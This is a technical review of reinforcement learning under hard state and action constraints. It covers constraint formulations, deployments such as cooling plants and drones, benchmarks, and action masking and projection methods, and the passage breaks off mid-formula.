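# Reinforcement learning with hard state and action constraints: why successes are scarce

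## Hard constraints, soft constraints and the learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The agent is not shown the right actions. It receives a number that scores the outcome of what it did, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Its best-known successes come from games and simulated control tasks, where a mistake during learning only reduces the reward. Many practical tasks also have conditions the agent must meet, such as that a car must not hit anyone or that a power network must stay within its voltage limits. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name the lack of safety assurance as a major barrier to using reinforcement learning for such tasks. The size of that barrier depends a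 good deal on what "must not" means, and researchers have defined it in several ways that are not equivalent.

### The learning problem

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. For a walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action a torque for each motor, and the reward the distance covered.

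A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Researchers often discount the return, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is a number slightly below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from there on. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return:

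$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

At the outset the agent does not know the transition probabilities. Model-free methods never estimate them and work from sampled episodes alone. One large family of methods uses the policy gradient, an estimate of how the expected return changes as θ changes. Leaving discounting aside, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t\Big],$$

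where G<sub>t</sub> is the return from step t onwards. A small step along this gradient makes actions that preceded high returns more probable and actions that preceded low returns less so. The formula averages over actions the agent has actually taken, which is why reinforcement learning needs exploration: an action that the agent never tries yields no data about its consequences.

Under the ε-greedy rule, the simplest method of exploration, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action it currently rates best. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that every action therefore keeps a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions, as long as ε stays fixed. This does little harm in a game. But if one action in ten is forbidden and ε is 0.1, the agent takes it on at least 1% of training steps, or about 10,000 times in a million.

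### Limits on actions and limits on states

An action constraint limits which actions the agent may take in its current state. For example, if a motor has a torque limit, the controller can reduce any commanded torque above that limit before sending it.

A state constraint limits which states the agent may visit. For example, a robot arm may be required not to touch a person. Contact depends on the arm's position and speed, its earlier commands, and what the person does, so it doesn't correspond to any single command. The agent controls the state only through its actions, so checking a state constraint requires predicting their effects. In some states, no command can still prevent a violation.

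State and action constraints are not perfectly distinct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may release a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. The rule mentions the state, but the robot can check it before opening its gripper, so in practice it works as an action constraint. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reports that in control engineering, limits on inputs are typically hard, while limits on states may be soft. The difference probably comes from whether the agent can check a limit before it acts.

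### Four kinds of constraint

Researchers usually add a constraint to an MDP by defining a cost, c, separate from the reward. The cost is normally non-negative and rises above zero when the agent violates a condition or uses up a limited resource. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) identify seven common ways to limit this cost. Four forms, ordered roughly from lenient to strict, cover most cases.

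**Expected total cost.** The policy must keep the average cost of an episode under a limit d:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

An MDP with limits of this kind is called a constrained MDP, or CMDP. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the return. An algorithm can therefore multiply the cost by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, subtract the result from the reward, and use ordinary reinforcement learning.

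**Violation probability.** The chance that an episode contains any violation at all must stay under a limit δ:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\, s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t \,\big] \le \delta$$

Control theorists call a limit δ on the probability of at least one violation a chance constraint. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use one in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* to bound a drone's probability of collision, and they stress that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violations, so a policy that keeps the expected number under δ also satisfies the chance constraint. The converse does not hold. A policy that enters a forbidden region in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for 500 steps has a violation probability of 0.01, but its expected number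 of violating steps per episode is 5.

**A budget never exceeded.** The running total of cost must stay within a budget B at every moment of every episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k} c(s_t, a_t) \le B \;\text{ for every } k\Big] = 1$$

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with fuel. The cost is the fuel burned, the budget is the tank's capacity, and a refuelling stop is a negative cost, though costs are usually non-negative. Because the budget must hold at every moment, a car with a 50-litre tank can't complete a route that burns 60 litres before a station that supplies 40, even though the net consumption is only 20 litres.

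A policy under such a budget also has to track its accumulated cost. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that depend only on the current state can be arbitrarily worse than policies that also track this total, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Wachi and colleagues show that, when costs are non-negative, staying within the budget is equivalent to never taking a step whose cost exceeds the remaining budget, so an agent that tracks the total can treat the budget as a constraint on each step.

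**Zero violations.** No step of any episode may incur a cost:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\, c(s_t, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t \,\big] = 0$$

Zhao and colleagues give a slightly more general version in which the cost of each transition must stay below a fixed threshold. The two versions are equivalent if c measures only the excess over that threshold.

The constraints in the list are not strictly ordered by strength. A policy with zero violations satisfies the other three, and one that never exceeds a budget also keeps its expected cost within the same limit. But the chance constraint and the budget can each allow policies that the other rules out, as three hypothetical policies show. In these examples, the limit on expected cost and the budget are both 25, and δ is 1%.

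| Policy | Expected cost | Violation probability | Budget | Zero violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 20 in every episode | met | broken | met | broken |
| Cost of 1,000 in one episode per thousand, otherwise none | met | met | broken | broken |
| No cost in any episode | met | met | met | met |

Of the four, the budget and the zero-violation constraint count as hard, because neither allows any probability of a breach. The budget limits only the total, so it tolerates individual costs along the way, which suits a resource such as fuel. When the cost marks a collision, the only sensible budget is zero, and the two constraints become one. Expected-cost limits are soft. So is a chance constraint with δ above zero, though Brunke and colleagues place it on its own level between soft and hard, with the hard constraint as the limiting case in which the required probability of satisfaction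 reaches one. A constraint can also apply at every step and still be soft. Wachi and colleagues list one that limits the *expected* cost at each step, which is still an average over episodes.

These distinctions disappear when the limit is zero. Costs are non-negative, so they can average to zero only if almost every episode costs nothing. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to restate the zero-violation problem as a CMDP with d = 0, which allows it to apply standard tools. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines hardness by the limit alone, so a constraint is hard if its limit equals the lowest possible cost and soft if its limit is any higher. Neither the restatement nor the definition establishes whether algorithms designed for positive limits still work at zero.

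*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions, aerospace attitude limits and grid voltages. It recommends soft constraints for preferences and for violations from which the system can recover, such as a small overshoot in speed. Some limits can be written as either, and *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both versions for a heat pump. The hard version minimises electricity use while keeping the room temperature within its bounds at every step, and the soft version minimises electricity use plus a weight times the size of any breach. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint, and the main advantage is that the agent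 can learn about safety from experience, without an explicit model of its own dynamics or its surroundings.

The meaning of "hard" varies between papers. In theoretical work on learning over many episodes, it often means that slack in one episode cannot offset an overshoot in another. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) and *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) both use the word this way. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) calls constraints "soft" when violations are summed in this way, without cancelling, and keeps "hard" for constraints that the learner satisfies in every round with high probability. Even then, it is the expected cost of the round that must be under the limit. In the benchmark *HASARD* (2025), "hard" refers to the severity of the consequence. Stepping on lava drains the agent's health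 in the soft setting and ends the episode in the hard setting. Ending the episode does not prevent the contact with lava, so this is not a hard constraint in the sense used here.

### Small probabilities and averages

A violation chance of one in a thousand per step sounds small. If the chances are independent across steps, the probability that a 1,000-step episode contains at least one violation is

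$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

About 63% of episodes contain at least one violation. To bring that down to 1%, the chance of a violation per step has to fall to about one in 100,000. Even then, a thousand such episodes will include about ten with a violation on average, and the chance that none has one is roughly 1 in 22,000. With any positive rate per step, a system that runs for long enough will produce violations.

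The 63% figure assumes that violations are independent, which is often a poor assumption because an agent that enters a forbidden region tends to stay there for a while. If one episode in a thousand is in violation at every step and the rest have no violations, the rate per step is still 0.001, but only 0.1% of episodes contain a violation. If the violations are instead spread as evenly as possible, every episode contains exactly one. The same per-step rate is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of episodes containing a violation, so it is not enough on its own to determine how safe an episode is.

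Averages over episodes hide a similar spread. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within their limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit.

They also measured the effect in trained policies. On a simulated navigation task with hazards, they trained an agent with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm for CMDPs, and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. The mean cost was 19, within the limit, but the costliest tenth of episodes averaged 139. These figures come from only three training runs, and the policy barely performed the task. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other algorithms whose mean costs exceeded the limit. But across nine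 pairings of algorithm and task, no policy kept the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes under the limit.

This is because the algorithms measure mean cost. A method that penalises cost with a Lagrange multiplier increases the penalty when the estimated mean exceeds the limit, so two policies with the same mean receive the same correction, however differently their costs are spread. The mean is also taken over starting states, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes, so a policy can offset failures from difficult starts with clean runs from easy ones. This may be acceptable for fuel or wear and tear, but not for collisions with people. A better optimiser would not help, because a policy can solve the averaged problem perfectly and still collide.

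### The finished policy and the learning process

All four formulas describe a single policy, but learning produces a long sequence of policies, π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>, …, π<sub>n</sub>, and it matters greatly which of them must satisfy the constraint. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, where only the final policy has to be feasible (satisfy the constraints), from safety during training, where every policy in the sequence has to be feasible. Mestres and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning algorithms guarantee neither.

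A method can meet one of these demands and fail the other, though people often conflate them. A driving policy can crash thousands of times in a simulator without hurting anyone, and it still meets the demand on the finished policy if it never crashes on the road. Wagner and colleagues address only that demand, assuming that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting that contains the damage. Conversely, an agent in offline reinforcement learning cannot cause a violation while it learns, because it learns from recorded data and does not act until training is over. The finished policy may still cause one later.

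Safety during training matters most where no adequate simulator exists and the agent has to learn on the real system. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as examples. A single violation there may be irrecoverable, so the ε-greedy agent with its 10,000 forbidden actions would be unacceptable. In their survey, methods that aim for safety only after convergence usually limit a cumulative cost, while those that aim for safety throughout training typically limit the cost of each step.

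The discussion below therefore covers the two demands separately, first whether a finished policy can be free of violations, and then whether an agent can learn without committing any.

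## Where reinforcement learning has succeeded and what constraints it faced

In most of the results that made reinforcement learning famous, the agent could fail any number of times while learning, and occasional failures afterwards did no harm. Failures can do more harm in physical systems. Some of these systems do run learned policies, but often a separate program or a human operator keeps the system within its limits.

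### Games, simulators and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning's early successes were in games. In 2015 DeepMind published an agent that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. A year later its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo first learned from records of human play, but its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its chess training took about 44 million games, and because it played both sides, it lost millions of them. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 2025 DreamerV3 had learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft without any human demonstrations.

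Simulated control works in the same way. A simulated robot that falls over is reset to its starting position, and the fall lowers its reward and uses a little computing time. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls this situation "simulator omnipotence", meaning that researchers own the process that generates their data and can produce millions of episodes at negligible cost. Rawat also finds that the field's successes depend on accurate simulators.

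Language models are the most recent large success. Developers give a model mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward it for each correct answer. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised one model's score on an American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to above 70%. Other developers use similar training, and the problems have since become much harder. As with AlphaZero, a mistake during training lowers the reward but does no other harm.

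### Cooling plants

Cooling is the best-documented use of reinforcement learning on working equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane at two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose the settings of the chiller plant, such as water temperatures and which machines to run, to minimise energy use. For three months at each site, the agent alternated with Trane's rule-based controller, usually a day at a time. The plants used about 9% and 13% less energy under the agent.

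Unusually, this agent learned on the real plant. The team had no accurate simulator, and their several months of records from the old controller held little information about what other choices would do, because that controller had kept making the same ones. The team therefore let the agent explore and retrained its neural networks every day on all the data so far. Each day of operation added only about 300 data points.

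The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its observations (sensor readings such as temperatures and flow rates). A program discarded every candidate action that broke an action constraint, so these constraints were certain to hold. The observation constraints depended on how the plant would respond, so the neural networks predicted the highest or lowest reading over a coming period, and the program discarded any action whose prediction, plus a margin for uncertainty, crossed the limit.

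Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee a hard constraint on future observations, and the site managers tolerated a small amount of violation. The agent met these constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some of the limits were too tight for either controller. The action constraints also caused trouble because in some situations they together ruled out every action, and the engineers had to work out with the site managers which constraints were necessary. The building's management system also ran safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

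In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. They then let it set the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units. Cooling energy per unit of server energy fell by 14% to 21%. The team saw no violation of the 25 °C limit on the air entering the servers in more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024.

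The account of how the system controls the cooling units does not mention a filter. The temperature limit entered training only as a reward penalty that grew smoothly as a sensor reading approached and passed 25 °C. The operator was cautious and at first let the policy control only four of the ten or eleven units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the others. After that went well, the operator gave the policy six units, and finally all of them.

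This is probably the strongest published case of a learned policy that satisfies a state constraint by itself, but the limit seems to have been easy to meet. The conventional controller also kept the air below 25 °C in a pair of 14-day runs. The policy had full control for only a small part of the time. In the main comparison, its full-control runs lasted one day in one room and a little over two days in the other. Moreover, 2,000 hours without a violation cannot establish a rate of zero. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate of one per 670 hours, or about 13 a year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours.

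Zhan and colleagues also compared algorithms on a small test rig with 22 servers, where they lowered the limit to 22 °C. Their method kept the air within that limit throughout six-hour runs. Two other learning algorithms used less energy than more cautious methods but let the air get too warm, which would have been unacceptable in the production rooms.

Other work on data centres suggests that enforcing the temperature limit outside the reward helps. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected unsafe actions before carrying them out. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system with a penalty in the reward, and still saved substantial power.

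### Factories and power stations

A test on a factory heating network went less well. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that ran two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store at a research factory in Darmstadt. The policy had learned in a simulator that engineers had calibrated against the real network, with errors of 5% to 6% in total energy use.

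In 90 simulated days, the policy had lower operating costs than the factory's rule-based controller, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. In three days on the real network, its costs were higher, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the water it supplied averaged 3.5 degrees below the target temperature, compared with 1.1 for the rule-based controller. The real test was short and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the difference in cost may not mean much, though the difference in temperature is harder to dismiss.

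This policy had two safeguards. An action mask, which removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one, kept each heat and power unit running for at least three hours once it had started. The buffer tank also had to stay between 45 and 85 °C during production, and if its temperature left that range, the rule-based controller took over until it returned. This fallback limited how long a violation lasted but could not prevent one, because it acted only after the limit had been crossed. Lademann and colleagues include these violations in the average temperature shortfall rather than counting them separately.

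In electricity generation, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cites DeepThermal, a system that adjusts combustion in four coal-fired power stations in China. It learned from historical records, as the data-centre policy did, and the two projects share a lead author. Running the grid itself is harder, because a wrong switching decision can overload other lines. Much of the research on grid control uses simulated networks, as in the competitions that the French grid operator RTE has organised since 2019.

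### Plasma, drones and legged robots

Reinforcement learning has also had impressive results on faster machines. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a learned policy to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnets for fusion research. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils and held the plasma in a series of chosen shapes. It learned in a simulator, where leaving the permitted operating range ended the episode with a large penalty, and then ran on the real machine without further training.

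In 2023, a drone called Swift from the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift had learned in a simulator that its developers corrected with data from real flights, and crashing reduced its reward. It still collided with the opponent in four of its ten defeats and with a gate in another four. In the other two, it was slower than the human pilot. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology, also controlled by a neural network, beat human champions at an event in Abu Dhabi.

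Reinforcement learning has also succeeded on legged robots. In 2022, ANYmal, a four-legged robot from Zurich, completed an hour-long hike in the Alps with a policy that had learned to walk in simulation. For a racing drone or a hiking robot, "do not crash" is a soft constraint in practice, because a team can repair the machine and try again.

When a robot must avoid all collisions, engineers usually put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) presents an open-source filter that enforces position, velocity, torque and collision constraints on any learned policy without retraining it.

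The table sets out the four physical cases with the fullest records.

| System | Result | Limits | What enforced them | Learned on the real system? | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller plants, 2022 | 9% and 13% less energy | 59 on actions, 24 on sensor readings | Program that discards actions; checks by the building system | Yes, with daily retraining | Some on sensor readings, about as many as the old controller |
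| Data-centre cooling, 2024 | 14–21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy | Air below 25 °C | Penalty in the reward; operator extended control in stages | No, from logs | None seen in over 2,000 hours |
| Factory heating, 2026 | Cost of 8.6 cents, against 8.3 for fixed rules | Tank at 45–85 °C during production; three-hour minimum runtime | Rule-based fallback; action mask | No, in a simulator | Not counted separately |
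| Drone racing, 2023 | 15 wins in 25 races | No collisions | Penalty in the reward | No, in a simulator corrected with flight data | Collisions in 8 of 10 defeats |

Only the chiller agent learned on the equipment it controlled, and its managers accepted some violations. The data-centre policy is the one with no recorded violations, and it did not explore. None of the four both learned on the real system and stayed within every state limit.

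### Successes under other names

Successes could still seem scarce only because of how people label, publish and test these systems. The legal moves of chess are a hard action constraint, and AlphaZero satisfied it in all 44 million of its training games because the program considers only legal moves. Yet people rarely describe AlphaZero as a success of safe reinforcement learning. The 59 action constraints on the chillers are another example. Such cases count under the definitions used here, so successes under hard constraints are common wherever a program can list the permitted actions in advance.

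Chess also has a requirement that resembles a state constraint: a player should never be checkmated. AlphaZero violated it in millions of its training games. Training made defeat rarer against any given opponent, but the method did not guarantee that AlphaZero would never lose, and it did not need to. A chemical plant could not keep operating if it treated its pressure limit this way. Relabelling therefore removes a good part of the gap, but only where it concerns actions rather than states.

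It is also not always clear which systems count as reinforcement learning, so a count of successes under constraints may include or omit one of the best-known examples, Google's data-centre cooling. Rawat does not list it among confirmed deployments, but Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe the core of their chiller algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres.

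### What firms do not publish

Companies have reasons to keep a working controller secret, so the published record may understate what exists. The evidence for this is only indirect. In a survey that excludes robotics, Rawat finds that confirmed deployments cluster in a few large platforms. This would fit either explanation: most other firms have no deployments to report, or they prefer not to report them.

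Firms may also keep failures secret, since they have even less reason to publish them than successes. The Darmstadt result, in which the controller lost to fixed rules, was probably published because the site is a university research factory. According to Lademann and colleagues, very few studies test reinforcement learning on real industrial energy systems, and most stop at simulation.

People who work on industrial control also describe the scarcity as real, and they give reasons other than secrecy. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that process plants typically need constraints to hold at every step, both while the agent learns and after deployment. Standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning mainly satisfy constraints on average, and only after training has finished.

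*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning rarely reaches production in safety-critical industry but disputes the cause. It argues that the algorithms perform well enough and that operators lack a principled test, with statistical guarantees, of whether a trained controller is safe to switch on. If that is right, some capable policies are going unused, and the number of deployments understates what the methods can do. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the heating policy in Darmstadt was switched on and performed worse than the rules it replaced.

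### The shortage of benchmarks

A lack of suitable test problems could also explain the lack of results, since researchers tend to improve what they can measure. Ding, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (2023) that reinforcement learning with hard constraints was rarely studied and that environments with complex hard constraints were lacking. They built three such environments to test their algorithm, RPO, which corrects a policy's proposed action until it satisfies a set of equations and inequalities. Two are mechanical balancing tasks, and the third involves operating a power grid with batteries. The constraints in all three involve only the current state and action, so they are action constraints in the sense used here.

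General benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning exist. *Safety Gymnasium* offers safety-critical single-agent and multi-agent tasks and a library of 16 algorithms, and *GUARD* (Zhao, 2024) provides a range of robots, tasks and constraint types. But most such benchmarks focus on robotics and control, and few include the interdependent rules of an industrial schedule.

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) built *SafeOR-Gym* to fill that gap. It contains nine planning and scheduling problems from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, supply chains and networks. The problems include deciding which power stations to switch on, blending raw materials to a specification, scheduling batches on shared equipment and planning compressor maintenance. Many of the constraints extend over time. For example, a generator that has just started must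 stay on for a minimum period, and a batch occupies its equipment for hours.

The team ran eight standard algorithms for constrained MDPs on these problems. Because most of the problems involve no randomness, they could also compute the best possible result with a conventional optimisation program that strictly obeys every constraint. They counted a problem as solved if at least one algorithm came within 35% of the best reward with an average cost below 25 per episode. By that standard, the algorithms solved five of the eight versions in the main comparison.

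A problem can therefore count as solved even when the algorithms violate its constraints. The deterministic version of the maintenance problem counts as solved, but the lowest average cost of any algorithm on it was about 20. The experiments set a cost budget of 25, so the algorithms were not required to reach zero. These results are informative about soft-constraint methods on problems with hard rules, but less so about methods that would enforce the rules directly, which Ramanujam and colleagues leave to future work.

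Some of the successes are still solid. In the simpler version of the power-station problem, one algorithm recorded no constraint violations and kept operating expenses within 12% of the optimum. In the inventory problem, all eight algorithms finished with no violations, although several earned far less than others.

The failures were severe. On the two batch-scheduling problems, every algorithm had an average cost between 71 and 84. On the blending problem, five algorithms earned almost no reward and still had costs of 180 to 270, while the two that earned a substantial reward had costs of more than 33,000. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the problems. Where a schedule depends on yes-or-no decisions, a small change in an action can make a feasible plan infeasible, and such abrupt changes give little guidance to methods that improve a policy by small steps along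 a gradient.

The comparison somewhat favours the optimisation program, because it has the equations of each problem and the learning agents have to discover them by trial. It does show that policies obeying all the rules exist and that the agents failed to find them. A shortage of benchmarks may have slowed research, but it can't explain failures on the benchmarks that now exist.

One of the additional problems shows the difference between the two kinds of constraint especially clearly. The agent runs a plant that makes liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon, and every hour it chooses a mixture of production patterns from the plant's own history. The program rescales each mixture so that the plant can carry it out, so the production limits hold automatically. The agent must also keep the tanks from overflowing and fill each day's orders completely. Those conditions depend on what it has produced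 over many hours, and all eight algorithms violated them, with average costs above 11,000 per episode.

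## Constraints on actions: masking, projection and lost gradients

A program can enforce other action constraints the same way it enforced the production limits at the liquefied-gas plant, before the agent's choice takes effect. If the program can describe the set A(s) of allowed actions in each state s, it can exclude or replace every other action, so the constraint holds from the first training step, however bad the policy is. How well the agent can learn under these interventions is less clear, and depends on how the program alters its choices.

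### Masking a list of actions

When the actions form a finite list, the usual method is masking. A policy network computes a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Masking sets the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity (in practice, a very large negative number) before the softmax, so these actions have zero probability when the program samples.

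Suppose a controller can charge a battery, leave it idle or discharge it, and the battery is empty:

| Action | Score | Probability | Masked score | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Discharge | 2 | 0.67 | −∞ | 0 |

If the agent draws "charge" and receives a return of 1, the policy gradient with respect to the action scores is +0.27 for charging, −0.27 for idling and zero for discharging. Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so masking does not bias learning.

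An easy mistake is to sample from the masked probabilities but compute the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the example, this gives discharging a gradient of −0.67, although the agent has never tried it. Huang and Ontañón tested this mistake in a simple strategy game in which the agent harvests resources. On the largest map, the agent needed 49% of its training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% when the gradient was correct.

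They also compared masking with a penalty for each invalid action. On the largest map, about 2 of the 576 squares held a unit the agent could command, so a random choice of square was valid about 0.3% of the time. With masking, the agent reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes, but with penalties it did so only on the smallest map and with only one of the four penalty sizes. On the three larger maps, no penalty gave an average return above 1. Most of the penalised agents learned to stop choosing invalid units, but they harvested almost nothing.

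*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why training without a mask goes wrong. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so learning not to discharge an empty battery also lowers the score of discharging in states the agent has not visited yet, including those where the battery is full. By the time the agent reaches those states, it may hardly ever try discharging, even when that is the right action.

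A masked agent does not learn which actions are invalid, though. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return on the largest map fell from 40 to 17, and the agent chose an invalid unit about 150 times per episode of at most 200 steps. For a hard constraint, the mask therefore has to stay after training. Zabounidis and colleagues also train the network to predict which actions are valid, so that it can run without an external mask, but its predictions can be wrong, so the constraint is no longer guaranteed.

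### Clipping and projection

Motor torques and power levels vary continuously, so there is no list to mask. If each component of the action has its own upper and lower limit, the allowed set is a box, and the program can clip each component to its range. Limits that link several components require more work. Suppose two motors share a power budget, so that a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1, and the policy network outputs the raw action u = (1.0, 0.6). Projection replaces it with the closest allowed action:

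$$P(u) = \arg\min_{a \in A(s)} \lVert a - u \rVert^2$$

Here the answer is (0.7, 0.3). When the limits are linear, finding it means solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, each time the agent acts. The answer is unique if the allowed set is convex, meaning the straight line between any two allowed actions stays inside the set.

Projection guarantees that actions satisfy the constraint, but it can prevent the agent from learning. For example, if a motor's torque a must lie between −1 and 1, projection turns raw outputs of 1.5 and 3 into 1. If the reward in the current state is −(a − 0.5)², the best torque is 0.5, and the reward's derivative at a = 1 is −1, which favors a lower torque. To update the network, the algorithm multiplies this derivative by the derivative of the projection with respect to the raw output. The projection's derivative is zero, because a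 small change to 1.5 or 3 still gives a torque of 1, so the product is zero and the network's weights don't change.

Random exploration helps less the further the policy's raw output is above the limit. If the policy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise brings a raw output of 1.5 below the limit in about 16% of draws, so the agent can discover that lower torques give higher rewards. With a raw output of 3, this happens about once in 30,000 draws.

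When an action has several components, only part of the gradient disappears. In the two-motor example, (1.5, 1.1) also projects to (0.7, 0.3), as does any other raw action directly outward from that point, perpendicular to the boundary. The gradient is zero in that direction but not along the boundary. The agent can therefore still learn how to divide the power between the motors, but not that it should use less. At a corner, where several limits apply at once, the gradient is zero in more directions.

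*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) traced the slow learning of projection methods to this effect and avoided differentiating through the projection. Its method finds the point in the allowed set that lies furthest in the direction of higher estimated value, moves the action part of the way there, and trains the network to reproduce the result. In the one-motor example, that point is −1, so a step of 5% moves the torque from 1 to 0.9, whether the raw output was 1.5 or 3. The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation and requires solving several extra optimisation problems per training step.

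*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradients can still be lost when the projection is moved out of the policy network and treated as part of the environment, so that the algorithm never differentiates through it. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates the return of each action. All raw actions that project to the same point earn the same return, so an accurate critic is flat across them and provides no gradient. An inaccurate critic may do better, because its errors can leave a slope.

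The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the raw action and its projection. If the penalty is added directly to the policy's training objective, it pulls a raw output of 3 back towards the boundary at 1, but the pull weakens to nothing there. In one illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, the policy stopped at the boundary even though a better action lay inside. If the penalty is added to the reward, the critic learns a smooth slope instead. Markgraf and colleagues adapted this idea to projections inside the policy by training an additional critic for the penalty. In their experiments, lost gradients did more harm when the projection was inside the policy, but with a suitable remedy this approach matched or beat projection outside the policy.

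### Staying inside the allowed set

Another approach is to design the network so that it cannot produce a forbidden action. For a single torque between −1 and 1, applying tanh to the output is enough. Tanh maps 1.5 to 0.905 and 3 to 0.995, and its derivatives at those points are 0.18 and 0.01, small but not zero.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, extend this to any convex set. They fix an anchor point u<sub>0</sub> inside the set and draw a ray from it through the raw output u. If u lies outside, q(u) is the point where the ray crosses the boundary, and otherwise q(u) = u. The action is then

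$$p(u) = u_0 + r\big(\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2\big)\,\big(q(u)-u_0\big),$$

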